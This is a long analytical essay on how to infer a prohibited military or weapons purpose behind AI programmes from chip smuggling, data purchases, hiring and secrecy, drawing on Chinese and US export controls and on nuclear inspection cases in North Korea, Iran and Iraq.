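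China's Export Control Law of 2020 has a catch-all clause that applies to exporters who know, should know or have heard from the authorities that an unlisted item may endanger national security or be used for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. The Ministry of Commerce's draft controls of October 2026 instead list 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and the ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

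The Chinese draft and the American rule treat remote access in opposite ways. The draft would control the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign army could therefore use a Chinese model over the internet without anyone needing a licence under the draft, although the general catch-all clause might still apply. Each government has restricted the route that worries it most, because China wants to keep control of its models and the United States wants to stop Chinese companies from using its chips.

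### Two smuggling prosecutions

In November 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against four people over exports of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Prosecutors alleged that the group bought chips through a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which had never taken part in a property deal. According to the indictment, 400 A100 chips reached China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two further shipments, one containing ten supercomputers with H100 chips and the other 50 standalone H200 chips.

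The red-flag procedure works only when the seller who can see the red flag is honest. A property company ordering AI chips is almost as odd as a bakery ordering lasers, but the person who allegedly supplied the chips, through an electronics company in Alabama, was one of the four accused. If the charges are right, the supplier already knew where the chips were going. A manufacturer further up the chain would have seen only an unremarkable order from an electronics company.

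In the second, much larger case, the department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. More than $50 million of the money came from China. Prosecutors alleged that in a related scheme, buyers acting for others told sellers that chips were for customers in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a company that appears not to exist.

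The false labels were far stronger evidence than anything on BIS's lists, since an honest distributor has no reason to disguise a genuine Nvidia product. But they appeared only after the sale, when the seller could no longer see the goods, so customs officers and warehouse staff were better placed to catch this scheme than the exporters the guidance addresses.

Neither prosecution established what the chips were for. In the related scheme, prosecutors said the accused had worked with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company. The US attorney in Texas called such chips integral to modern military applications, which describes what they can do. The department did not identify a weapon or military unit the chips were intended for, and it did not need to, because the offence was complete once the accused had knowingly tried to send them to China without a licence.

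Sometimes even the destination is uncertain. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) described reports that Megaspeed had made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. To infer a military purpose from those deals, an analyst would first have to establish that the chips had left the places where Megaspeed was supposed to keep them.

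### Why smuggling proves less than it does in nuclear cases

Carlson calls illicit procurement a strong indicator of undeclared nuclear activities, arguing that legitimate civil programmes don't rely on it because the costs and the damage to a state's reputation would be too great. A state that wants electricity can usually buy reactor fuel openly under safeguards, so one that secretly buys centrifuge parts has rejected a cheaper and safer way of meeting its declared need.

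American rules restrict Chinese AI companies' access to advanced chips whether the chips are for weapons design or online shopping, so an entirely commercial company may have a strong motive to buy smuggled ones. Traders have a motive to supply them because scarce chips sell at a premium. Their willingness to break the law is therefore evidence of the profit available, not of what the final buyer intends.

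Illicit buying is weaker evidence of a prohibited purpose when innocent programmes often do it too. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of nuclear weapons programmes buy illicitly, compared with 1 percent of peaceful nuclear programmes. The likelihood ratio is 50, so with a base rate of 4 percent, an illicit purchase raises the probability of a weapons programme to 68 percent. If half of prohibited AI programmes buy smuggled chips but a quarter of innocent ones do too, the ratio is only 2, and the probability rises from 4 percent to about 8 percent. Even an analyst who is certain that a company smuggled chips would then have little reason to think it is building a weapon.

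The broader an export rule is, the weaker a violation is as evidence of military purpose. If the United States refused chips only to weapons developers and sold them freely to other Chinese companies, an innocent company would have little reason to smuggle. Broad controls may keep more chips from the Chinese army, but they also give commercial and military firms the same reason to hide their purchases.

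For the same reason, smuggling becomes more suspicious when buyers can get chips lawfully. The licences that Commerce approved in 2025 and 2026 might have allowed this, but few chips appear to have arrived. If chips did become easy to obtain under licence, a company that still paid a smuggler's premium might be doing so because it expected the government to refuse its application or wanted to keep the purchase out of official records. An ordinary firm could also smuggle because it wanted chips more advanced than the licences allow, so the analyst would need to compare what the company smuggled with what it could have bought lawfully.

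The buyer's identity also matters. According to BIS's 2025 guidance, China uses advanced chips for electronic warfare, autonomous military systems and the design of nuclear weapons and missiles. Some smuggled chips may well go to such work. Delivery to a weapons institute would be good evidence of this, but delivery to a cloud company with thousands of customers would not. Investigators who arrest a trader at an American warehouse often stop the shipment before they can learn who would have received it.

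A lack of smuggling is not very reassuring either. Carlson points out that export denials have little effect on a programme that does not depend on legitimate purchases. A Chinese weapons laboratory could use domestic chips, chips imported before October 2022, or spare capacity at a company that obtained its chips lawfully.

Smuggling would be much more informative under a capability-based ban such as the draft superintelligence agreement. A company that smuggled 400 chips into an undeclared building would break that agreement, whatever it planned to do with them.

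### Cost, vagueness and the regulators' answer

Exporters complain that this system makes them do an intelligence agency's work without its information. A server maker cannot intercept a reseller's messages or question its bank. It may lose the order to a less careful competitor if it refuses to ship, but if it ships and the chips end up in Shenzhen, prosecutors will search its emails for signs that it should have known. The lists of red flags are explicitly incomplete, so a company that checks all 29 general ones and all 11 for AI chips still cannot be sure it has done enough.

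The rules also change quickly. BIS issued a due-diligence rule in January 2025, and the Semiconductor Industry Association responded in March with its *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025). The AI chip guidance followed in May. The rule on affiliates came in September, and BIS suspended it within two months. The remote-access rule took effect on the day it was published, before public comments were due. Morrison Foerster suggests that industry comment on the computing threshold and on how to count linked data centres, both of which determine whether many operators need a licence.

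BIS partly answers this in its guidance. An exporter who sees no red flag has no duty to investigate, and one in doubt can leave the decision to the government by applying for a licence. BIS estimates that the application form takes 29.7 minutes to complete. That figure leaves out most of the burden, which comes from tracing owners, visiting data centres and waiting for an answer while the customer looks for another supplier. The answer is also weaker for AI chips than for most goods, because all but a few large buyers raise at least one of the first two AI red flags.

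Regulators' better argument for keeping the lists open-ended is that a complete list would tell smugglers exactly what to avoid. Smugglers would soon be using five-year-old companies with good websites and plausible data centres. Someone also has to question the buyer before the chips leave, and often only the seller can. When it announced the remote-access rule, BIS (2026) justified it in similar terms, saying it should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

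BIS can reduce the uncertainty by publishing what it knows. In May 2025 it warned that companies had probably broken American rules in designing and making certain Chinese chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend series. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* observed that the warning in effect transferred BIS's knowledge to the industry. This made it harder for companies to claim ignorance, but it also meant that they didn't each have to investigate the chips' origin on their own.

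The agency could do the same for red flags by reporting how many flagged orders turned out to be innocent. Its lists come mainly from schemes that officials have caught and, like the Los Alamos checklist, omit how often honest buyers do the same things. With figures for honest and dishonest buyers, BIS could drop the red flags that nearly every customer shows, and exporters could focus on those that distinguish a smuggler from a new business.

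## Reading data acquisition and specialist hiring

Even a seller who checks everything about an order of chips may not learn what they are for, but some of the data and skills that go into an AI system have far fewer uses than chips do. Hickey gives the example of fine-tuning a general image-recognition model on satellite and sensor data to detect the movements of a rival's missiles. Few businesses would want such data. Very few software companies need someone who can tell two submarines apart by their sound, whereas almost any of them might hire someone who can train language models.

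### The Los Alamos personnel signs

In a short section on people in the 1978 Los Alamos checklist, Dougherty expected a weapons programme to assemble a group of good scientists, and listed five signs that a country had done so. The signs are that top scientists stop publishing, that they move to undisclosed or inaccessible places, that the country sends many people to advanced countries for technical training, that it recalls trained scientists from abroad, and that leading scientists from different fields begin working closely together, such as specialists in fluid motion with physicists.

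An AI company might move its best image-recognition researchers from its main office to an undisclosed, guarded building. Such a move is a weaker sign of a prohibited purpose than it was in nuclear work. Nuclear scientists had to go where the material and test equipment were, but AI researchers can run experiments on a distant cluster from their usual desks, so a secret project may not need to move anyone. Innocent developers also hide teams to keep rivals from copying their methods.

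A government recall of scientists from abroad could look like ordinary hiring, because a list of job changes does not show whether a researcher left California for Beijing on government orders or for a better salary. It would be more suspicious if ten specialists in radar images gave up well-paid jobs in the same month to join a state institute that paid them less. Training abroad is almost no evidence of a prohibited purpose, because ordinary AI companies everywhere employ people with foreign degrees.

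An unusual combination of disciplines among a company's hires is more promising evidence, but it is suspicious only when none of the company's products explains it. The developer of a general assistant needs software engineers and chip specialists but has no obvious need for torpedo designers. AI companies do, however, hire doctors, lawyers and chemists to help them sell to hospitals, law firms and chemical manufacturers.

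Under a capability-based ban, monitors would look for general AI research skills. Scher estimates that the researchers relevant to frontier AI number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to monitor. Intelligence agencies could look for hiring in financial records, and inspectors could interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. But Scher also expects AI systems to do much of this research within several years. Projects could then run many copies of a model and recruit fewer people, so all the personnel signs will probably weaken.

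### What the Chinese army asks for

China's army publishes many of its requests for AI products. For the CSET study *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the requests, had the model translate them, and then read a large subset themselves. The table shows some of the data the army wanted to collect or analyse. The right-hand column is an assessment of who else wants similar data and does not come from the study.

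| Data | Military use | Other likely users |
|---|---|---|
| Optical and radar satellite images | Finding and tracking targets | Insurers, mapping companies, farm advisers |
| Sonar data and ocean noise | Detecting submarines, improving torpedo homing | Marine biologists, ports, survey companies |
| Sea temperature and salinity | Predicting sonar conditions | Weather services, fishing fleets |
| Ships' position broadcasts | Learning normal traffic patterns | Shipping companies, insurers |
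| Logs of network activity | Detecting intruders | Almost any large organisation |
| News, video and social media | Forecasting unrest and political tension | News organisations, advertisers |

Every type of data in the table has civilian users, so the type alone is weak evidence of purpose. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult or impossible to tell whether a maritime request is for research, routine safety or military operations. They assume a military or security purpose because the army is the buyer. That assumption is reasonable in a study of army requests, but not for an analyst who finds the same data at a private company.

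The specification of the data a programme seeks can reveal more about its purpose than the type of data. In unclear cases, Probasco and colleagues decided whether a request was for targeting partly by the quality of data it required, since guiding a munition usually takes better data than general surveillance. Dougherty similarly wrote that foreign scientists might buy an American calculation code for reactor studies, but a letter asking the code's author how to use it at higher pressures or temperatures could be a sign of weapons work. An AI company might likewise buy satellite images for crop forecasts, but if it needed each image within minutes, it would have to explain why.

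The study covers only unclassified requests, and the army may never have received a working product from many of them. Most had small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by task because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The documents are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so other researchers cannot easily check how Probasco and colleagues interpreted them.

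### A Llama model for military intelligence

One Chinese project shows how little an army may need to acquire. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) described ChatBIT. The researchers took a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, which Meta had released for anyone to download, and fine-tuned it on about 100,000 dialogue records on military subjects. ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher than Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on four measures of how closely answers matched the wording of reference answers. Such measures are only a rough guide to whether an answer is correct.

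The military connection was clear from the paper. Two of its six authors worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. The Japan Times (2024) carried a Reuters report that the tool was meant to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions. The funding would have been poor evidence of that connection, since the only grant listed came from Beijing's natural science foundation, a civilian body.

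Before publication, an outsider could have noticed very little. Zhang and colleagues collected the dialogue records online, so no seller saw an order for military data. The training also needed little computation. If each record contained 500 tokens and the researchers trained on the set three times, one H100 running at the speed assumed for the hypothetical site would finish in about eight hours, using about a thousandth of the computation that the draft superintelligence agreement would leave unrestricted.

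ChatBIT's data are good evidence of a military purpose, but a ban on a class of weapon would probably allow an assistant that answers questions about military news. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judges that the Chinese army and defence industry are probably prioritising models fine-tuned for intelligence tasks, because general models are limited in that work. If so, analysts should expect many more projects like ChatBIT.

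### A procedure, applied to sonar

To judge a data set, an analyst can list its civilian uses, ask whether the programme has a product that needs it, and check whether the quantity and labels fit that product. The same steps work for a new employee, with the person's speciality replacing the labels.

Suppose a treaty bans torpedoes that choose their own targets. A company that surveys the seabed for owners of wind farms and cables has bought a large set of underwater recordings and hired six sonar engineers. It might be helping to build a banned torpedo.

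The recordings have many civilian uses. *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) lists vessel traffic management, fisheries enforcement and ocean noise monitoring. *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings* (2026) adds that organisations record ship noise for years at a time because it endangers marine ecosystems. JASCO, which makes underwater listening equipment, supplied the processing system for a station that Canada's transport ministry commissioned to protect killer whales. A defence customer may also be listening for animals. Canada's defence research agency, for example, uses JASCO's buoys to monitor for marine mammals in naval training areas.

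Next, the analyst checks whether the company has a product that needs the recordings. Seabed surveyors mostly use active sonar, which sends out pulses of sound and turns the echoes into images. Recognising ships usually requires passive recordings, which an underwater microphone makes without sending out any sound. Images of wrecks and cables therefore fit the survey business, but recordings of passing ships do not, unless the company also sells something like noise monitoring around construction sites. If it does, it should be able to name a customer.

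A large collection of ship recordings is less suspicious than it used to be. ShipsEar, a widely used public dataset from 2016, contains 2.8 hours of recordings. ONCship, which Cao and colleagues built from the open archive of a Canadian civilian observatory, contains 4,521 hours. A private collection of 1,000 hours would have been extraordinary ten years ago, but anyone can now assemble more than that from free sources.

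The number of hours can also mislead. Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, built another large set from the same Canadian archive, with funding from the Pentagon's research agency. When they varied the number of ships and the amount of audio separately, doubling the number of different ships improved a model's accuracy by 2.4 to 2.6 percentage points, while doubling the hours improved it by only 0.8 to 1.3. An analyst should therefore count ships as well as hours. Ten thousand hours from one wind farm may contain the same few supply boats, and could be less useful for recognising ships than a much smaller set with thousands of vessels.

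A company that labels recordings by individual ship may want to track particular vessels, but a careful civilian team would want the same labels. Tracking is technically possible, since in tests by Cao and colleagues, models picked the right ship from a list of known ones more than half the time. But Hashemi and colleagues used ship identities to keep recordings of the same vessel from appearing in both the training and test sets. When researchers fail to do this, a model can memorise individual ships, and its measured accuracy can be 10 to 48 points too high.

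Recordings that the open archives probably lack are the most informative. Public datasets label recordings using the identity signals that ships broadcast, which warships can switch off and submerged submarines do not send. The military also removes some of the sound. Defense One's *The Navy Is Tracking Some Strange Sounds Coming from the Ocean* (2014) described how a Canadian base could divert the live feed from underwater microphones off Vancouver Island and keep the recordings of navy ships' engines and propellers. A company that has submarine recordings labelled by class and speed probably got them from a navy, made them itself or went to great trouble to find them.

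| Acquisition | Fit with the survey business | Evidence of naval weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| Seabed images labelled for wrecks and cables | Good | Almost none |
| Ship noise labelled by vessel type | Good if the company sells noise monitoring | Weak |
| Ship noise labelled by individual vessel | Fair | Weak |
| Submarine noise labelled by class and speed | Poor | Strong |
| Engineers who map the seabed | Good | Almost none |
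| Engineers who designed torpedo homing systems | Poor, though general sonar skills transfer | Moderate |

Many sonar engineers trained in a navy, so a military background is common in innocent survey companies. In an invented example, 8 of 200 survey companies are helping to build the banned torpedo. Former navy engineers work at 7 of those 8 and at 144 of the other 192, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Only 4.6 percent of the companies with such engineers are guilty. Four of the 8 guilty companies hold labelled submarine recordings, compared with 4 of the other 192, so the likelihood ratio for the recordings is 24.

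Even so, half of the companies with submarine recordings are innocent. They might hold permitted navy contracts to detect submarines or make them quieter. To separate them from the guilty companies, the analyst would need data closer to the banned function, such as recordings from a torpedo's own sensors during test runs.

### Weapons specialists who test for safety

The leading AI developers would look alarming if judged only by their hiring. In July 2026, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that Anthropic had 32 openings for people who would prevent misuse of its models in areas ranging from explosives to nuclear weapons. OpenAI was recruiting a researcher in biological and chemical risks for up to $445,000 a year. Anthropic said that it regularly hired experts in sensitive fields to test its systems before release. It would once have been unusual for an AI company to employ a weapons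 specialist, but this is now a normal part of safety work at a large developer.

The procedure can still help, because safety testing is a civilian use that only some programmes need. A company that offers a powerful model to millions of people has more reason to employ nuclear specialists for this work than a developer with no outside users. A developer whose specialists work on a separate military product would have to explain their hiring differently. Open advertising is mildly reassuring, because a secret weapons programme would probably recruit more quietly. According to Axios, Anthropic names the exact harm in its job titles to attract the right candidates.

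Safety testing as an explanation for the hiring does not rule out a weapons purpose. Specialists who know which answers are dangerous could also judge whether a weapons model's answers are correct, and questions written to test one model could help train another. An analyst should therefore ask who receives the specialists' work. Test results that lead to refusals in a public model are good evidence that the purpose was safety.

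### Substitutes for rare data

A programme can also avoid buying rare data by generating it. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) describes a system that creates artificial underwater recordings because real ones with reliable physical labels are scarce. Its developers choose the vessel, its operating state, the way sound travels through the water and the background noise, so the labels on each recording correctly describe how it was made. *SCTD 3.0* (2026) reports that sonar-image researchers also generate artificial data, partly because military secrecy keeps most real collections closed.

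General models further reduce the need for labelled ship recordings. *Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings* found that models trained on other kinds of sound could recognise ships with far fewer labelled recordings. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (2026) adapted speech models to the same task, using two public datasets. A company could therefore begin work on naval sonar with a downloaded speech model and free recordings of cargo ships, and neither would attract attention.

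These methods probably do not remove the need for real data. A developer cannot simulate a particular submarine accurately without knowing something about how it sounds, and a navy would be unwise to trust a model that nobody had tested on real recordings. The developer may no longer need to buy a large dataset, but a small, very specific test set would still be useful, and analysts who look only for bulk orders will miss it.

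An army can also rely on data gathered by a private firm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a private Chinese firm, Jing'an, said it had used ship and flight data to locate more than 100 American warships and record over 100,000 military movements. American officials doubted that such firms could penetrate US forces' stealth communications. Even so, an army that buys a firm's finished analysis never has to order the underlying data, and the firm may have other customers who give it an innocent reason to collect that data.

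Navies with their own submarines have the least need to buy recordings, since they can record their own vessels and any foreign ones that their sonar picks up. A navy could fine-tune a commercial model on those recordings inside its own network, without buying data or hiring anyone new. Submarine recordings are therefore a useful warning sign in a private company, but a lack of purchases is almost no evidence of what a navy is doing.

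## Reading secrecy, concealment and refused access

A navy that trains a model on its own recordings, inside its own network, leaves outsiders almost nothing to find. An analyst may then start to treat the secrecy itself as evidence. In 1942 a Soviet physicist reasoned this way and concluded, correctly, that other countries were working on nuclear fission in secret. In 2003 similar reasoning helped persuade the American and British governments that Iraq had weapons it had destroyed about twelve years earlier. The strength of secrecy as evidence depends on what an organisation is keeping secret and whether it has promised to reveal it.

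### Four kinds of secrecy

Ordinary confidentiality means keeping methods, results or customers private, as nearly every business does. Security classification is a government's legal restriction on who may see information, and it covers payrolls and building plans as well as weapons. Some organisations go further and hide the fact that a site or project exists. Others break an agreement to declare a site or admit inspectors. The table gives invented figures for how often each would occur.

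| Kind of secrecy | Innocent programmes that show it | Prohibited programmes that show it | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidentiality | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
| Security classification | 30% | 75% | 2.5 |
| Hiding that a site or project exists | 3% | 45% | 15 |
| Breaking a duty to declare or admit inspectors | 1% | 40% | 40 |

If the base rate of prohibited purpose is 4 percent, classification would raise the probability of such a purpose to about 9 percent, a hidden site would raise it to 38 percent, and a broken duty would raise it to 63 percent.

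The ratios rise because each kind of secrecy does more harm to an innocent programme than the one above it and has fewer innocent uses. A company can keep a training method secret and still show visitors the building where the method is used. If it hides the building too, it can't easily recruit, borrow money or attract customers. Breaking a duty to reveal something also brings penalties and suspicion, and it is harder to excuse because the state or company knew when it accepted the duty what it would have to reveal. The figures would differ between countries. If a government routinely hides lawful intelligence sites, foreign analysts can learn much less from one more hidden site.

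Even ordinary confidentiality can lead people to guess what is being kept secret. In January 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard heard of a telegram to a colleague in New York saying that Frédéric Joliot's experiments in Paris were secret. Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilard attributed the secrecy to scientists' usual caution about publishing first, and guessed that Joliot was studying fission. The guess was right, but the telegram was poor evidence for it. Joliot began his fission experiments only after the colleague had left Paris, and it is still unclear what the telegram was about.

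### The missing fission papers

Georgy Flyorov, who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge work on a uranium bomb. He had noticed that recent physics journals from the United States, Britain and Germany no longer mentioned fission, and correctly inferred that scientists there were "up to something", as Pais (1990) put it in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*.

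The silence was informative because fission had been one of the most active subjects in physics since its discovery in December 1938, and researchers do not normally abandon such a subject in several countries at once. They also had little commercial reason to hide the work, since nobody had yet built a reactor.

The missing fission papers that Flyorov noticed had another possible explanation. Smyth (1945), in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, notes that most American physicists had moved into war work, which soon cut the number of papers reaching the censors almost to nothing. TIME reported during the war that American science in general had adopted "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. Some fission papers would therefore have disappeared even without a bomb project. A stronger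 test would have compared fission with a neighbouring subject of no military interest, to see whether the number of fission papers had fallen faster.

The dates also limit what Flyorov could infer from the silence. American physicists imposed nearly complete censorship on fission research in the summer of 1940, through a committee they ran themselves, because they feared what Germany might do with their results. The government had provided only $6,000 for the work by then. By November 1941 it had approved about $300,000 for 16 projects, and it decided on a major expansion only that December. If Flyorov had written his letter in late 1940, he would have had much the same evidence and would have been wrong to infer a large American bomb programme.

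Germany's silence was also misleading because the country essentially decided not to go ahead with a bomb. The historian David Holloway explains this in *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, and says that perhaps 1,000 people still worked on Germany's uranium project. The missing papers were therefore evidence that scientists in all three countries took the military uses of fission seriously, but not of which governments had decided to build a weapon.

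It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the same museum's *Georgy Flerov*. Soviet spies had meanwhile obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books (1995). The report was much better evidence than silence because it described the work itself.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

Dougherty's Los Alamos checklist includes ways a state might obstruct nuclear inspectors without expelling them. It might object repeatedly to the inspectors the agency chooses, close part of a plant because of an accidental spill, or leave a "pilot" facility out of its declaration. The last sign on the list is withdrawal from safeguards.

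North Korea went through much of this sequence in under a year. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. The agency's samples indicated several operations over different years, which suggested that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite images also showed two undeclared sites that appeared to hold waste from plutonium separation. Analysis of that waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made.

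In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency asked North Korea to allow a special inspection, the agency's procedure for visiting places that a state has not declared. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) explains that these inspections need the state's permission, but the agency can take a refusal to the United Nations Security Council. North Korea refused, saying that the two sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April the agency's board referred the case to the Council.

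North Korea's refusal was convincing evidence because the agency already had samples that contradicted the declaration, and had asked to see two particular places where it could resolve the contradiction. Refusal alone would have been weaker evidence, since a state may well have non-nuclear military sites that it does not want foreigners to see. An innocent state could probably have settled the matter by letting inspectors take a few more samples, but North Korea threatened to leave the treaty, a course far more damaging to itself.

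North Korea's refusal to let inspectors examine two sites supported the conclusion that it was hiding plutonium production, but could not show how much plutonium there was. American estimates in the 1990s ranged from none to enough for one or two bombs, and inspectors never examined the sites to narrow that range. North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### Iran's undeclared sites and changing accounts

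In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Under the older rules that Iran still followed, it had to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, so hiding the construction was suspicious but not in itself a breach. In 2003, Iran accepted a stricter rule that required it to report a new facility as soon as it decided to build one, but it renounced the rule in 2007. When Iran disclosed a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, in September 2009, the International Atomic Energy Agency held that Iran had no right to renounce the rule alone and should have declared the plant earlier.

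Iran's accounts of its work were more damaging than the hidden buildings. In early 2003 it told inspectors that the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran had made centrifuge parts but had never tested them with uranium. It did not let them take samples there until August, after it had substantially renovated the workshop. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and in October Iran admitted testing centrifuges there with uranium gas.

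An honest government can also correct a mistake, particularly if its officials didn't know what another department was doing. But some honest corrections should come before inspectors find the problem. Iran tended to make its important admissions after a discovery, and it usually admitted little more than what had already been discovered. This pattern is much better evidence of deliberate concealment than the number of corrections alone.

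*The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019), which draws on documents that Israel took from an Iranian archive in 2018, reports that officials divided up the research that continued after Iran halted its main weapons programme in 2003. They kept work with a plausible civilian explanation in the open, such as better ways to measure neutrons, and hid work that had none. If this is right, finding a hidden project would have been strong evidence of a weapons purpose. Taking the open projects at face value would also have been a mistake, because officials had selected them for their innocent appearance.

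The archive also suggests that the concealment worked rather well. Arnold and colleagues say the IAEA was wrong to conclude in 2015 that the work never got past feasibility studies, because the documents appear to show that by 2003 Iran had completed a weapon design and was preparing to manufacture it. Iran says the archive is a fabrication. Arnold and colleagues saw only a selection, chosen by Israeli officials, and could not authenticate it themselves, but they found it convincing because it was so detailed and fitted what was already public.

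### Iraq before 2003

Iraq had earned its reputation for concealment. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, inspectors learned after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had run a massive secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared work. The Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, but Iraq declared only some of them and hid others. In the summer of 1991 it secretly destroyed much of what it had hidden, without inspectors present or full records. It denied having made biological weapons until 1995, when the defection of Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and inspectors' questions about its purchases forced it to admit that it had.

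By 2002 many officials therefore saw no need for a new explanation when Iraq cooperated poorly. They also had a serious argument that Iraq was hiding weapons. Sanctions had cost it a fortune in lost oil sales, and Saddam could apparently have ended them by opening his files and sites. It was hard to see why he would give up that money if he had no weapons.

Gaps in Iraq's records increased suspicion that it was hiding weapons. Hans Blix, who led the United Nations inspectors, told the Security Council in January 2003 that an Iraqi air force document left 6,500 chemical bombs, containing about 1,000 tonnes of agent, unaccounted for. In February he warned that "one must not jump to the conclusion that they exist". The records would have shown the same gap whether Iraq had hidden the bombs or had used, destroyed or miscounted them.

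Three official inquiries examined the result after the invasion of Iraq. Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. His team found a few old chemical shells but no credible sign that production had restarted.

In Britain, Lord Butler's committee found in July 2004 that intelligence assessments had tended to overreact to earlier errors. Analysts who had underestimated Iraq's nuclear work before 1991 were anxious not to repeat the mistake. The committee was also surprised that neither officials nor intelligence agencies had re-examined their evidence in early 2003, when inspectors were repeatedly finding no weapons.

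The American commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Analysts had in effect presumed that Iraq had weapons and required evidence that it did not before they would doubt it. This presumption was one of several layered assumptions in their estimate. The commission criticised the agencies for expressing far more certainty than their evidence could support, though it did not consider the basic suspicion unreasonable given Iraq's history.

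Duelfer's report gives several other motives for Saddam's behaviour. Saddam regarded Iran as his main enemy and wanted it to think that Iraq might still have chemical weapons, so full disclosure to the inspectors would have removed a deterrent. He also feared that inspections of his palaces would help the United States to find and kill him. That fear had some basis, since the press reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq. Duelfer also concluded that Saddam wanted to keep the skills needed to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. Iraq's poor cooperation was therefore partly connected to banned weapons, but it was not evidence of a stockpile.

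Invented figures show how much these motives matter. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that Iraq has weapons and thinks 95 percent of states with hidden weapons would cooperate poorly. If only 10 percent of states without weapons would do the same, poor cooperation raises the probability that Iraq has weapons to about 90 percent. But a state with Iraq's enemies, fears and missing records might cooperate poorly 70 percent of the time even if it had no weapons, in which case the probability rises only to 58 percent.

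The general ratio of 40 for a broken duty would have been badly misleading here, because it describes a typical innocent state and Iraq without weapons was an atypical one.

### When an empty search counts as successful deception

Analysts who believe that a state is good at hiding weapons can explain any failure to find one by assuming that the state moved it in time. Since they would also treat finding a weapon as proof of guilt, no result could count in the state's favour, and the search no longer tests whether the state is guilty.

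This reasoning is partly correct. The next table uses invented figures. Analysts think a state is 80 percent likely to have weapons, which could be hidden badly or well. Inspectors would find badly hidden weapons 90 percent of the time and well-hidden ones 10 percent of the time.

| Explanation | Probability before the search | Probability after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons | 20% | 33% |
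| Weapons, badly hidden | 40% | 7% |
| Weapons, well hidden | 40% | 60% |

The empty search lowers the total probability of weapons from 80 to 67 percent, because it almost eliminates the possibility that they were badly hidden. It also raises the probability of skilled deception from 40 to 60 percent, and an analyst who looks only at that row will feel that the search has confirmed the suspicion. If the analyst had assumed from the start that all the weapons would be well hidden, the total would have fallen only to 78 percent. Skilled deception can make an empty search nearly worthless as evidence of innocence, but it cannot make the search raise the total probability of weapons.

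Signs that someone has cleaned a site are a positive finding, unlike secrecy or refused access. The renovation at Kalaye Electric was suspicious even before the laboratory reported enriched uranium. In 2018 Israel accused Iran of storing nuclear equipment at a warehouse, and satellite images showed a large quantity of material leaving it. Inspectors reportedly arrived in 2019, when the warehouse was largely empty. The IAEA later reported uranium particles there that Iran could not credibly explain.

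Iraq shows that a state can have an innocent reason to remove traces of weapons work. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, played the Security Council recordings of Iraqi officers who seemed to be removing evidence before an inspection. In one, an officer ordered the words "nerve agents" removed from radio instructions. *Saddam's Delusions* (Woods, Lacey and Murray 2006), which draws on captured Iraqi documents, concludes that such orders were part of an attempt to comply. Earlier inspectors had kept finding leftovers from old programmes, so the government told its units to make sure that nothing remained. An army hiding a current programme would have given nearly the same order. Physical samples distinguish Iran from Iraq better, because Iran's contained uranium that its account could not explain, while Iraq's gave no sign of a current programme.

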